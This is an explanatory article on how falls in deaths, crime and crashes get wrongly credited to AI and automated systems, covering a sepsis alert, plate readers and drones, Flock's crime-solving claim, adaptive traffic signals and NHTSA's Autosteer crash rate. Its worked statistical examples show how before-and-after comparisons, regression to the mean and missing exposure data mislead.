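# How good outcomes get wrongly credited to AI systems in policing, medicine and traffic

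## What it takes to credit an outcome to a system

Police forces, hospitals and road agencies use a growing range of software, including programs that forecast where burglaries will happen, warn that a patient is getting worse, identify drivers who run red lights, or drive cars. When crimes, deaths or crashes fall after such a system arrives, the system often gets the credit, sometimes rightly. Misattributed success is a good outcome credited to a system that caused only part of it or none of it. A city or hospital that makes this mistake may keep paying for a system that does little, and may trust the next one too much.

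Cape Regional Medical Center, a 242-bed hospital in New Jersey, switched on a machine-learning alert for sepsis in February 2017. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can cause organ failure, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. The software scored each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and a high score led to a phone call to a clinician. From November to January, before the alert, 30 of 407 sepsis-related patients (7.37%) died in the hospital. From February to May, 2.93% did. In *Reducing patient mortality, length of stay and readmissions*, McCoy and Das reported this as a 60% reduction and concluded in their abstract that the algorithm "improved patient outcomes". McCoy was the hospital's chief medical officer, and Das worked for Dascena, the company that made the software.

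In their limitations section, the two write that they cannot draw conclusions about cause and effect because the project had no randomised design. They are right, because theirs was a before-and-after study, which compares outcomes before and after a system's introduction with no separate comparison group. Such a study cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of everything else that changed at the hospital between winter and spring.

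The published counts give a more specific reason for doubt, because most of the 60% fall in the death rate came from a rise in the number of patients the deaths were divided by. The hospital had 30 sepsis-related deaths in the 92 days before the alert and about 27 in the 98 days the researchers counted afterwards, so deaths per day fell by about 16%, while patients in the sepsis-related group rose from about 4.4 a day to about 9.4.

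News coverage can drop a study's caution. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, Xi (2026) summarised a study of automatic hospital alerts and described only an association. Europa Press (2026), apparently covering the same study, ran the headline *Una IA reduce un 18% la mortalidad de los pacientes hospitalizados* ("An AI reduces mortality among hospitalised patients by 18%").

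### What would have happened anyway

A system's effect is the difference between the actual outcome and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or places without the system. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. At Cape Regional, for example, the alert was on in spring 2017, so nobody could see how that same spring would have gone without it. Every claim about an effect relies on a stand-in for the counterfactual. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* therefore asks evaluators to establish whether, and to what extent, an intervention produced its intended impacts before anyone credits it with them.

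A before-and-after study uses the past as its stand-in. That works only if nothing else would have changed. Usually something would have, and it helps to write the observed change as a sum:

observed change = effect + background trend + regression to the mean + co-interventions + changes in how people record the outcome

This breakdown is an accounting device, and its parts can interact, but anyone who claims the whole change as the system's effect has to argue that the other four terms are zero. The change also includes ordinary chance variation.

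A background trend is a rise or fall that was happening anyway, including in places without the system, and it can be large. Homicides across 66 large US police agencies were 15.2% lower in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and they fell in 49 of the 66, according to *Murders plunge 15% in America's biggest cities* (Contreras, 2026). If a department bought a prediction tool in January and saw homicides drop 15% by autumn, it would only have matched the average, so the drop alone wouldn't show that the tool worked. Anyone reading a single city's figures, such as the fall in San Francisco's car break-ins, first has to check what happened elsewhere.

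It is still unclear why crime is falling across the United States. *From AI tools to alcohol drops* (Contreras, 2026) lists AI-assisted policing as one theory, alongside less drinking, an ageing population and the return of normal routines after the pandemic. Leonard Sipes, a former Justice Department statistician, told Contreras that it was too early to know whether AI had had a major effect, though he was confident that licence plate readers work. On deterrence, however, Piza's (2026) research review, *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology*, found that well-designed field experiments consistently show plate-reader patrols deter crime no more than ordinary patrols do.

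Seasonal changes in mortality can also be mistaken for a system's effect. In north-western Spain, *Temporal Trends in the Chronobiology and Epidemiology of Sepsis Admissions* found that sepsis mortality peaked in December and January, with a smaller peak in July and August. Cape Regional's baseline included December and January, but its later period included neither month. McCoy and Das themselves say the baseline may have been an unusually busy time, when staff could have overlooked more cases.

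Co-interventions are other measures introduced at about the same time as the system. Cape Regional ran training sessions on the alert before the launch, and a team of clinicians, administrators and Dascena staff met regularly afterwards. Some of that attention to sepsis might have helped even without the software. In policing, the extra measures can matter more than the device. Piza reports that closed-circuit cameras combined with measures such as directed patrols or better street lighting were associated with crime reductions of about 34%, against roughly 13% for camera schemes overall. A city that adds cameras and patrols in the same month and credits the cameras is probably crediting the wrong measure, or at least giving the cameras too much credit.

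The last term, recording, is easy to overlook because the recorded figures can change when nothing else does. Tulsa had the steepest homicide decline in Contreras's figures for 2026, at 71.4%, but its police had also changed crime-reporting systems, which may affect the comparison. The problem is subtler in medicine. Sepsis has no single decisive test, so the number of cases depends partly on how hard clinicians look. In Massachusetts, sepsis hospitalisations more than tripled in a decade, and Biesack (2026), in *Beyond the Alert*, asks how much of the rise in diagnoses is real illness and how much is documentation. If doctors start to label milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among sepsis patients falls even if no more people survive. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

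It may explain a good part of the long decline in sepsis mortality. Luhr, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in sepsis mortality over time in randomised sepsis trials*, pooled the usual-care patients from 44 trials and found that their death rate fell by 0.42 percentage points a year between 1991 and 2013, with none of the experimental treatments. Once the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were on entry, they could no longer detect a trend. (Fewer trials reported those severity scores, so the adjusted analyses were also worse at detecting one.)

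The same thing may have happened at Cape Regional. The hospital counted patients as sepsis-related if they met at least two of a short list of warning signs, such as a fast pulse or a fever, at any point in their stay. McCoy and Das note that the alerts may have prompted staff to check those signs more often. With more checks, staff would find more patients who met the definition, and the extra patients would probably be less ill.

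### Regression to the mean

Places or patients chosen at an unusually bad moment tend to look better later, even without help. This is called regression to the mean, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* states that it appears whenever two paired measurements are less than perfectly correlated. An extreme first measurement is usually due partly to luck, which does not carry over to the second.

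Suppose a city has 1,000 road junctions, each with a true average of 10 crashes a year. The yearly counts vary by chance, following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Most junctions record between 7 and 13 crashes, but about 49 record 16 or more, and those 49 average 17.1. If the city puts a camera at each of the 49 and the cameras do nothing, those junctions will still average about 10 crashes the next year, because 10 was their true average all along. The city can then announce a drop of about 42%.

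Some junctions really are more dangerous than others, so part of a bad junction's excess in crashes usually lasts and the spurious drop is smaller, though it can still be large. In *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, Gallagher and Fisher (2019) selected San Antonio junctions with very high crash totals in 2003, much as Houston had chosen sites for its red-light cameras, and treated them as if they had cameras. Crashes at those junctions fell sharply in 2004 even though they had no real cameras.

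Officials tend to install safety devices where the numbers have just been bad. This is sensible policy, but it makes it hard to tell how much the devices help. Understanding Uncertainty, a website on statistics and risk, notes that speed cameras tend to go in after a spate of accidents and then get the credit when the spate ends. For several years Scotland's official bulletin compared the three years before installation with the latest three years at more than 400 camera sites, and Transport Scotland acknowledged that these comparisons made no allowance for trend or for regression to the mean. Fatal and serious collisions were falling by 4% a year nationally, which alone amounts to a drop of about 22% over six years.

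Traffic engineers have a standard correction, the empirical Bayes method. It replaces a junction's recorded count with a blend:

expected crashes = w × (prediction from similar junctions) + (1 − w) × (recorded crashes)

The size of the correction depends on the weight w. In the example above the right weight is 1, because the junctions are identical and the recorded excess is due entirely to chance. With a weight of 0.05, a junction that recorded 17.1 crashes gets an expected count of 16.7, so nearly all of the false drop remains. Gallagher and Fisher cite a published camera evaluation with weights of about 0.03 to 0.06. In their own simulations, the method estimated reductions of between 6% and 41% for cameras that had no effect.

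A low weight is correct when junctions differ in lasting ways, because a high count then mostly reflects real danger. The simulations tested the hard case for the method, since they redrew much of the variation each year. But an evaluator with only a couple of years of data will often struggle to tell lasting danger from a run of bad luck.

### Comparison groups and randomised trials

A better stand-in for the counterfactual is a set of places that did not get the system, followed over the same period. Difference-in-differences takes the change where the system was introduced and subtracts the change where it was not:

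effect = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose burglaries fell from 100 to 80 in the districts that used a prediction tool and from 100 to 85 in the others. The estimated effect of the tool is (80 − 100) − (85 − 100) = −5, or 5 burglaries prevented. A before-and-after comparison of only the districts that used the tool would give 20.

The subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the system, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but Gallagher and Fisher point out that nobody can know how the group with the system would have changed afterwards without it. Any other difference between the groups that also affects the outcome is confounding, and the choice of comparison group can determine whether the system appears to work. In the first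 nine months of 2026, homicides rose 24.5% in New York and fell 21.2% in Philadelphia, so almost any policing tool would look good with New York as the comparison and poor with Philadelphia.

A comparison group doesn't automatically correct for regression to the mean either. Gallagher and Fisher simulated a thousand junctions, gave fake cameras to the 50 with the most crashes and used the next 50 as the comparison. Difference-in-differences showed crash reductions of 39% to 58%, although the true effect was zero. The worst 50 had been unluckier than the next 50, so their crash counts fell more. The estimated effect of switching the fake cameras off, years after the junctions were selected, was correctly close to zero.

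A randomised trial avoids the problem of selection because chance decides which people, places or periods get the system. On average, the groups then start out alike, even in ways nobody has measured, and any bad luck at the start is spread evenly between them. A clear example comes from a programme that didn't use AI. In Camden, New Jersey, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients who kept returning to hospital. *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. Admissions among patients in the programme appeared to fall by 38 percentage points from the six months before enrolment to the six months after, but they fell by a similar amount in the control group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group.

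Everyone in the trial had been in hospital at least twice in about six months, so the researchers had enrolled them all during a bad period. Finkelstein, who led the trial, explains in *Hospital spending and 'regression to the mean'* (2020) that the control group showed what would have happened to the treated patients without the programme.

A confidence interval expresses how much uncertainty chance still leaves. The method used to build a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In Camden the difference in readmissions was 0.82 percentage points, with an interval from −5.97 to 7.61. The data are compatible with a modest benefit or harm, but they are strong evidence against an effect anywhere near 38 points.

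Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on the number of events more than most people expect. A trial needs about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a death rate from 7% to 5.6%, which would be an excellent result for software. A study also loses power when its outcome includes many events that the system is unlikely to affect. Gallagher and Fisher criticise a study that looked for the effect of red-light cameras in citywide fatal crash rates. If 2% of a city's crashes happen at camera junctions, cameras that halved the crashes there would cut the city's total by 1%.

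### From prediction to outcome

These methods can show whether an effect exists. Following a prediction through to the outcome helps explain why or why not. A prediction improves an outcome only if it is right, people didn't already know it, they act on it, and their action helps.

A system can catch 80% of cases and reduce deaths by only 3%. In an invented example, 100 patients will die of sepsis unless something changes. An alert flags 80 of them, but clinicians already suspected sepsis in 50 of those, so the alert adds new information for only 30. Staff treat 15 of the 30 sooner than they would have without the alert, and the earlier treatment saves 3.

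Vendors and developers usually have the best evidence on the first link. McCoy and Das cite earlier tests on past records in which the algorithm caught 93% of sepsis cases, but that figure doesn't show how many of those cases the nurses would have caught on their own. The hospital had trouble with the third link as soon as it switched the software on. Clinicians reported that the alerts called for more bedside assessments than they could carry out, and the team changed the threshold so that the software flagged fewer patients. Police cameras depend on the same link. Piza reports that cameras reduced crime by about 15% where staff watched the feeds live and had no significant effect where nobody did.

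As for the fourth link, plausible treatments often fail. Of the 44 sepsis trials that Luhr and colleagues gathered, four showed a survival benefit, and larger studies of two of those four treatments did not find it again.

A process measure records what staff did, such as time to antibiotics or number of arrests. An outcome measure records what people ultimately care about, such as deaths, crimes or injuries. At Cape Regional, compliance with a standard bundle of sepsis care rose from an average of 49% in 2016 to 72.7% after the hospital introduced the alert. Compliance is a process measure, so the rise is evidence that staff behaved differently, though McCoy and Das say they cannot tell whether the alert was the reason. Process measures are attractive because they change sooner and require fewer patients. They support a claim about deaths only to the extent that separate evidence shows the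 action saves lives.

Studies can also fail to credit a system for a good outcome. If burglaries rise from 100 to 105 where police use a tool and from 100 to 115 elsewhere, a before-and-after comparison makes the tool look like a failure, while difference-in-differences shows 10 burglaries prevented. A system that detects more crime or illness can look harmful because it raises the recorded totals. Small benefits are especially easy to miss. Detecting the 3% reduction in the invented example, from a starting death rate of 7%, would take more than 200,000 patients in each group. A finding of "no significant difference" in a trial of a few hundred people is weak evidence that a system does nothing.

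Even the Camden result is disputed. The original analysis counted everyone assigned to the programme, including patients who hardly took part. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) took participation into account and found lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days among patients who engaged more. They argue that the first analysis missed real effects. They may be right, but patients who keep appointments with a care team probably differ from those who do not in ways that are hard to adjust for. Some of the researchers also work for the organisation that runs the programme.

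## Before-and-after figures from cities, police and vendors

Most public claims for AI in policing and traffic management rest on before-and-after figures. These are easy to produce, since a police department already counts crimes and only has to compare this year's total with last year's. A press office can choose the starting year, the type of crime and the date of the announcement, and it has little reason to announce that thefts rose after the city bought cameras. The published figures are therefore probably skewed toward good results, and they also lack a comparison group.

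Before-and-after figures still carry some information. A cause has to come before its effect, and a measure that one city took cannot easily explain a fall in cities that never took it. With enough dates and figures from elsewhere, a reader can often rule out part of a claim.

### San Francisco's car break-ins

San Francisco had nearly 30,000 reported car break-ins in 2019 and around 5,000 in the twelve months to September 2026, a fall of about 83%. Asher (2026), in *Is Technology Driving Down San Francisco's Vehicle Burglaries?*, took these counts from the police department's open data. Asher saw no reason to doubt the fall, partly because other cities' figures moved the same way, though a drop that steep can be a sign that the police changed how they record a crime. Most of the more than a dozen auto glass shops that ABC7 News contacted also reported a clear slowdown in business, according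 to a report that KVIA carried.

City officials give much of the credit to automatic plate readers and drones. Plate readers are roadside cameras whose software reads the number plate of each passing car and alerts police to wanted cars. The city activated its plate readers in March 2024, and police began to fly drones a month later, according to ABC7 News' *SFPD credits surveillance drones with aiding crime decline*. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier of plate readers to police, installed the cameras under a plan for 400.

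The officials' case is reasonable. Police say a few organised crews commit most of the break-ins, and the crews travel by car, which a plate reader can find. The City of San Francisco's *San Francisco Police Using New Technology to Target Auto Break-Ins* describes an example from 22 August 2024. Plate readers alerted officers to a suspect car, and a drone filmed its occupants stealing luggage from a family's vehicle on the Embarcadero. The drone then followed the car across the city, and officers arrested three armed suspects without a chase. Break-ins were 72% lower in June 2024 than in June 2023, and 70% lower in July.

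In 2025 the San Francisco Police Department counted more than 500 arrests that its new Real-Time Investigation Center had assisted, including 207 with license plate readers and 43 with drones. Police spokesman Evan Sernoffsky has also argued that the technology could prevent break-ins without an arrest, because criminals now expect to be caught.

Thefts from vehicles also fell much more in San Francisco than in the rest of California. GrowSF's *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026) reports that they fell 78% in the city and 37% statewide between 2022 and 2025. GrowSF is a local advocacy group that supports police use of drones and cameras, but the figures come from the state's justice department. For every 100 thefts in 2022, San Francisco had 22 in 2025, about 65% fewer than the 63 it would have had if it had matched the statewide fall. The gap between the city and the rest of California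 is somewhat wider, because the statewide figure includes San Francisco.

Asher's comparison of large cities supports the same conclusion. Almost every city with data had fewer break-ins in 2025 than in 2022, and none had a larger drop than San Francisco, which had the most in 2022. Some regression to the mean is likely from such a high starting point, but chance alone barely changes a count in the tens of thousands. So the background trend explains a good part of San Francisco's drop, and something local probably explains the rest.

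The dates make it unlikely that cameras or drones were the main cause of the drop in car break-ins. On 26 August 2023, when break-ins were level with 2022, city leaders announced more patrols, plainclothes operations, investigations of organised crews and bait cars, which police park as traps. About three months later, the San Francisco Mayor's Office reported in *Increased Enforcement Against Car Break-Ins Leads to Significant Decrease Citywide* that break-ins had halved from a year earlier. It credited bait cars, plainclothes officers and aggressive prosecutions. At the time, the mayor was still asking the city's legislature to allow the plate readers.

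City of San Francisco's *San Francisco's New Public Safety Camera Technology Delivering Early Results* fills in the following spring, when the first 100 cameras were up. Together the city's own announcements give this sequence:

| Period | Break-ins compared with a year earlier | Plate readers and drones |
|---|---|---|
| Up to late August 2023 | About level | Not yet in use |
| September 2023 to about November 2023 | Down 50% | Not yet in use |
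| January to May 2024 | Down 51% | Plate readers from March, drones from about April |
| June 2024 | Down 72% | 100 cameras up, 300 more due by July |
| July 2024 | Down 70% | Network due to be complete |

The 72% figure for June 2024 uses a baseline of June 2023, before the autumn crackdown. If break-ins had stayed at half their old level, the city could have announced a 50% fall in June 2024 without any cameras.

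Yearly totals obscure the sequence even more. GrowSF's *Targeted Policing Helped Drive Car Break-Ins to a 22-Year Low* (2026) compares a 57% fall in the city in 2024 with falls of 17.7% in California and about 15% nationally. Suppose, as a rough model, that the city had 100 break-ins a day for the first eight months of 2023 and 50 a day from September. The 2023 average would be about 83 a day. If the rate stayed at 50 throughout 2024, the yearly figures would still show a 40% fall, and whatever the city introduced in 2024 would seem to deserve the credit.

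The table also contains the best evidence for the technology. Break-ins were down about 50% year on year from autumn to spring, then about 70% just as most of the cameras were due to go up. That is a further drop of around 40% from the already reduced level. Cameras and drones may well have contributed to it, but the bait cars and plainclothes operations were still running, the drones and the plate readers arrived within weeks of each other, and two summer months are not much evidence. The effect of the crackdown might also have worn off without new tools, in which case the technology deserves some credit for keeping break-ins low. The citywide figures can't establish whether the technology had either effect.

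Asher's specific doubt is about drones. Using the city's records for 2025 and 2026, he compared the estimated hour of each break-in with the hour it was reported. (He dropped incidents timed at exactly midnight, since many of those probably had no known time.) Break-ins usually happen at night and owners report them during the day, so a drone that takes off after the call will often arrive hours too late. This is a strong objection to drones as a response to emergency calls, but a weaker one to operations like the Embarcadero case, where police were already looking for a particular car. Even there, 43 arrests with drones, for crimes of all kinds, seem too few to explain a drop of tens of thousands of break-ins.

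That is just possible, because the crime is so concentrated. Police investigators told the Mayor's Office that taking one crew off the street can immediately cut break-ins by as much as 10%. If every such arrest cut the remaining break-ins by 10%, seven arrests would more than halve the total. But the same calculation is equally good evidence for crediting the bait cars and the prosecutors, which were in place earlier.

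The 500 arrests are a process measure, and police might have made some of them without the technology. The department's announcement lists 166 arrests over stolen vehicles and 80 for robbery but gives no number for car break-ins, the crime that fell so much. Vendors also credit their products for the drop in crime. Skydio, which makes police drones, advertised a session called *How DFR is Driving San Francisco's Drop in Auto Theft and Larceny* (DFR stands for "drone as first responder").

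Even GrowSF, which supports the technology, thinks the abrupt change in September 2023 points to police disrupting repeat offenders and the market for stolen goods, with cameras and drones in a supporting role. That seems about right, since the technology did not start the fall and nobody has yet shown how much it added. A better test would compare the areas around the first 100 cameras with the areas that got the other 300 later, although crews that drive all over the city would make that comparison less clear too.

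### Credit for a national decline

The US violent crime rate fell 9.7% in 2025, the largest yearly fall since national estimates began 90 years ago, and the murder rate fell 18.5%. Contreras records a range of people besides San Francisco's officials claiming credit. The Trump administration pointed to National Guard deployments in cities such as Washington and Memphis, and Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, pointed to increased prosecutions there. Insha Rahman, president of the Vera Institute of Justice, which campaigns for criminal justice reform, credited cities' spending on youth jobs, mental health treatment and violence prevention.

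Rahman and Sipes, the former Justice Department statistician, both noted that crime also fell in cities that had no Guard deployment and hadn't changed how they prosecute. Rahman's own explanation and the theory that AI tools drove the decline should be checked the same way, against cities where the proposed cause was absent. A list of cities that adopted AI tools and then saw less crime would not be enough to support the AI theory.

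A list of places where crime fell can prove little about the cause, as an example from California shows. In July 2026 the Governor of California (2026) named five counties where highway patrol teams had worked and vehicle thefts had dropped in 2025. The same announcement put the fall in the statewide theft rate at 25.8%. Although the governor's office chose which counties to name, only Kern (31.4%) and Alameda (36.1%) had clearly larger falls than the state as a whole. Thefts fell by about the same as the statewide rate in San Diego County (25.7%), and by less in Sacramento County (23%) and San Bernardino County (23.3%).

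Nationally, vehicle thefts fell 23% in 2025 after falling 17% in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Vehicle Thefts Declined Nearly 25% Last Year* (2026). The National Insurance Crime Bureau, which compiled the figures, credited prevention efforts by police, carmakers, insurers and itself.

### Denver switches its cameras off

Critics of plate readers can make the same mistake in the other direction. Denver installed more than 100 Flock cameras in May 2024 and let the contract lapse at the end of March 2026, before the replacements were working. Police recorded 439 stolen vehicles in April 2025 and 312 in April 2026, after the cameras were off. Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026), drawing on the local broadcaster 9NEWS, took the 29% fall as a sign that the cameras might not have made much difference. Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez, a city councillor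 who had voted against the cameras, said she was not surprised.

But thefts across Colorado fell by 39% over the same period, so Denver did worse than the state. The gap grows when Denver is taken out of the state's figures. A 39% fall that amounts to 521 fewer thefts implies about 1,336 thefts statewide in April 2025 and 815 a year later. Subtracting Denver leaves 897 and 503, a fall of 44% in the rest of Colorado. (This assumes that the city and the state count thefts in the same way.) If Denver had kept pace with everywhere else, it would have had about 246 thefts in April 2026:

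439 × (503 ÷ 897) ≈ 246

It had 312, or 66 more. With a comparison group, the figures hint that switching off the cameras did harm, even though the headline seemed to show they were useless.

This is only weak evidence. Even if thefts were independent events, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 45 in either direction, and the real margin is wider because thieves often steal in runs. Denver might also have been falling behind the rest of the state before the cameras went off, and two Aprils are too few to tell. The wider metropolitan area doesn't seem to have fallen behind, with thefts down about 40% from January to early June. The comparison could also understate the effect of turning the cameras off, since thieves who don't know they are off may still be deterred, and one month may be too short for the damage to show.

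The figures from the years before the switch-off don't support crediting the cameras either. Colorado's car thefts were already down 22% in the first four months of 2023, from 14,684 to 11,473, according to the Denver Gazette. Denver didn't get its first Flock camera until a year later. Several other measures date from around then. Axios' *Reported car thefts plummet in Denver* (2025) describes a new undercover team that targeted theft rings and repeat offenders, and a program that let owners share a stolen car's GPS location with police. A 2023 state law also increased the penalties for stealing cheap cars.

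Colorado's decline in auto thefts then continued at about the same rate with or without Denver's cameras. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado auto theft down 34 percent in 2025* reports a 39% fall from July 2025 to February 2026, when the cameras were still on. Its *Colorado auto theft down 35 percent at midyear* reports a 35% fall for the first half of 2026, which includes three months without them.

The opposite story comes from Richmond, California, where car thefts rose 33% after the city cut its cameras, according to Garry's List, an advocacy blog. Without the trend before the cut and figures from nearby cities that kept their cameras, Richmond's figure is no better as evidence than Denver's. Measuring the cameras' effect requires following many places over many months, as one outside study of 216 police agencies did. Flock Safety promotes that study's finding of an 11% fall in vehicle theft.

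### Flock's 10% of reported crime

Police often defend plate readers instead as tools for solving crimes that have already happened. Colorado Politics (2026) reported that city sources in Denver credited the readers with recovering more than 400 stolen cars. The boldest claim of this kind comes from the vendor Flock Safety, whose *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) puts the number of crimes solved with its technology at more than 700,000 a year. The claim was still on the company's website in 2026.

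Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* explains where the number came from. Between April and June 2023, the company surveyed police agencies that used its cameras and kept the 123 responses that met its criteria. It then combined the agencies' figures on solved crimes with FBI data and used regression, a method for relating one quantity to several others at once, to find which factors were associated with a high rate of camera-assisted solutions. These factors included the number of cameras per officer and the number of nearby agencies with Flock cameras. The company then applied the results to all its customers, in more than 5,000 communities, and added up the estimates.

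All 123 agencies had the cameras, so the regression can compare heavy users with light users but not agencies with and without Flock. The survey also counted crimes that police solved with the cameras' help, some of which they might have solved anyway. A detective who already has a suspect's name, for example, may still look up the car. The agencies with good enough records to answer such a survey may also be the ones that use the system most, which would inflate the total when Flock scaled it up.

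The total is hard to believe in any case. By the FBI's figures for 2022, police cleared about 37% of reported violent crimes and 12% of reported property crimes, usually by making an arrest, or roughly 1.2 million crimes nationwide. If Flock helped with 700,000 of them, its cameras played a part in more than half of all the crimes that American police solved. The two counts may not cover quite the same offences, but the difference would have to be large to make the total plausible.

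Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, one of the academics named on the study, also has doubts about it. Flock employees carried out the work, with oversight from Nhan and another outside researcher. Nhan said "I personally would have done things much differently", according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He had since changed the direction of his research on Flock because he found police departments' records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics. Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime…* (2024) reports that he also said he and his colleague joined late and that the framing of the research worried him.

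In a later, larger Flock survey of nearly 700 agencies, more than 40% said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because police recover most stolen cars anyway. In Colorado, the recovery rate was 86% in 2023, before Denver had its cameras, and 80% in 2025.

Plate readers surely solve many crimes, and the Embarcadero arrests are a believable example, but the 10% figure doesn't show how many.

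### Adaptive traffic signals

Before-and-after figures for traffic signals depend a lot on how good the old system was. Many signals follow fixed timing plans that engineers based on past traffic counts, and these plans get worse as traffic changes. Adaptive signals adjust their timings to current traffic.

A well-known example is Surtrac, a traffic signal system. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University tested it at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012 and reported that travel times fell by about 25%, waiting times by about 40% and emissions by about 21%, compared with the existing signal control. Surtrac is AI in an older sense that does not depend on machine learning. The computer at each junction repeatedly works out the best schedule for approaching vehicles and sends the expected outflow to neighbouring junctions.

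Google's Green Light leaves the existing signals in place. It uses AI and driving data from Google Maps to model a junction, then recommends changes to the signal timing, which the city's engineers can accept or ignore. Google has reported early results of up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. These are the best cases, so a city should expect less on average. NoTraffic, a company that has promoted its results in Tucson, instead uses machine learning to recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians in data from its roadside sensors.

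The size of a reported improvement depends on the baseline. Suppose a trip along a main road takes 10 minutes under a timing plan that nobody has updated for years. An engineer with fresh traffic counts could cut it to 8.5 minutes, and an adaptive system cuts it to 8. The vendor can truthfully report a 20% improvement. But the system saves about 6% compared with the engineer's plan, and a city needs that figure to decide whether to buy the system or pay the engineer.

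Field evaluations elsewhere have been less favourable. In Omaha, travel times with adaptive signals were no better than before. In Champaign, Illinois, they were longer in the directions that the signal timing is supposed to favour. One plausible reason is that a good fixed plan already gives the main flow a run of green lights, so a system that responds to every approach can take green time away from it. Drivers on the side roads may gain from that, but a study that times only trips along the main road would miss it. A vendor's study could miss longer delays on side roads in the same way.

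These unfavourable results are also before-and-after comparisons, and roadworks or a change in traffic could have distorted them. Results for one adaptive system on one road are also weak evidence about a different system elsewhere. But signals are much easier to test properly than police cameras, because engineers can switch between timing plans overnight. A city could update its old plan, choose at random each morning whether to run that plan or the adaptive system, and time trips in every direction for a few months.

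## Crash rates of automated driving compared with human driving

A raw count of crashes is a poor guide to how safe a fleet of cars is, because a fleet that drives twice as far will usually have more crashes even if its cars have improved. Researchers therefore divide the count by exposure, the amount of activity over which harm could occur. For cars that usually means distance:

crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven

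Companies that make automated driving systems compare their systems' crash rate with that of human drivers and credit the difference to their software. But the two rates may include different kinds of crashes, and one may be based on safer roads or incomplete mileage records.

An assistance system can appear to reduce crashes, even if it prevents none, because drivers use it on safer roads. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, whether or not the system is on. If motorways make up 90% of the miles driven with the system but only 30% of the miles driven without it, there will be 1.3 crashes per million miles with the system and 3.1 without it.

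assisted: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 4) = 1.3 crashes per million miles

manual: (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 4) = 3.1 crashes per million miles

The assisted crash rate is 58% lower, although the system has prevented no crashes. The rates with and without the system are the same when motorway and city driving are compared separately.

The comparison also depends on the unit used, as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, points out. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, which is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash involving one of its own cars, so 3.3 is the right comparison. If the 1.9 figure were used instead, a fleet with an average crash rate would look about three-quarters worse than average.

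### Autosteer and the missing miles

In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, announced that the crash rate of Tesla cars had dropped by almost 40% after they received Autosteer. NHTSA describes Autosteer, part of Tesla's older driver-assistance package Autopilot, as detecting lane markings and nearby vehicles to keep the car in its lane. NHTSA counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, and these fell from about 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. Tesla promoted the finding, according to Claims Journal (2019).

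NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. A data analysis company in Maryland sued for them and received them in November 2018, almost two years after the announcement. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs the calculation:

before Autosteer: 86 crashes ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million

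after Autosteer: 192 crashes ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million

NHTSA's figure of 64.8 million miles driven before Autosteer was installed was far too low. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer, but Tesla apparently supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after. The two readings matched for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. For another 8,881 cars the readings differed, and NHTSA left out all the miles driven between them. Those miles totaled nearly 60 million, about 2.6 times the "before" mileage NHTSA counted for the same cars.

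Another 14,260 cars had no mileage reading from before Autosteer was installed. NHTSA recorded zero miles for them in that period but still counted their 15 airbag crashes. It also counted three "before" crashes in cars that it assumed had Autosteer from the day of sale. So 18 of the 86 "before" crashes had no matching mileage, which raised the "before" rate and made the later rate look like an improvement. Quality Control Systems Corp. notes that the drop would have been even larger if more of the mileage had been missing.

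A rough correction removes the drop. If we take only the 14,595 cars with some recorded mileage before Autosteer, and assume that half of the missing miles came before installation and half after, the rate is about 0.72 before and 0.75 after. The even split is a guess, since the gaps weren't random, but the result shows how much the 40% drop depended on counting unknown miles as zero.

For the 5,714 cars with complete records, the airbag crash rate rose by 59% after they received Autosteer, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This does not show that Autosteer causes crashes. These cars are 13% of the total, and nobody has explained why their records were complete when most were not. Cars destroyed in a crash before they could receive Autosteer are missing from the data, so the "before" rate is probably too low. In the company's own statistical model, cars that drove further were less likely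 to have had a crash, which is odd and suggests that even these mileages may be unreliable.

NHTSA's comparison also had no control group, although Teslas of the same models and years whose owners never got Autopilot were an obvious choice. The Highway Loss Data Institute found a more modest effect in insurance records. Enabling Autopilot was associated with 13% fewer collision claims, but with no significant change in other kinds of claims, including injury claims. By May 2018, NHTSA itself was calling its calculation "cursory".

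### Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving

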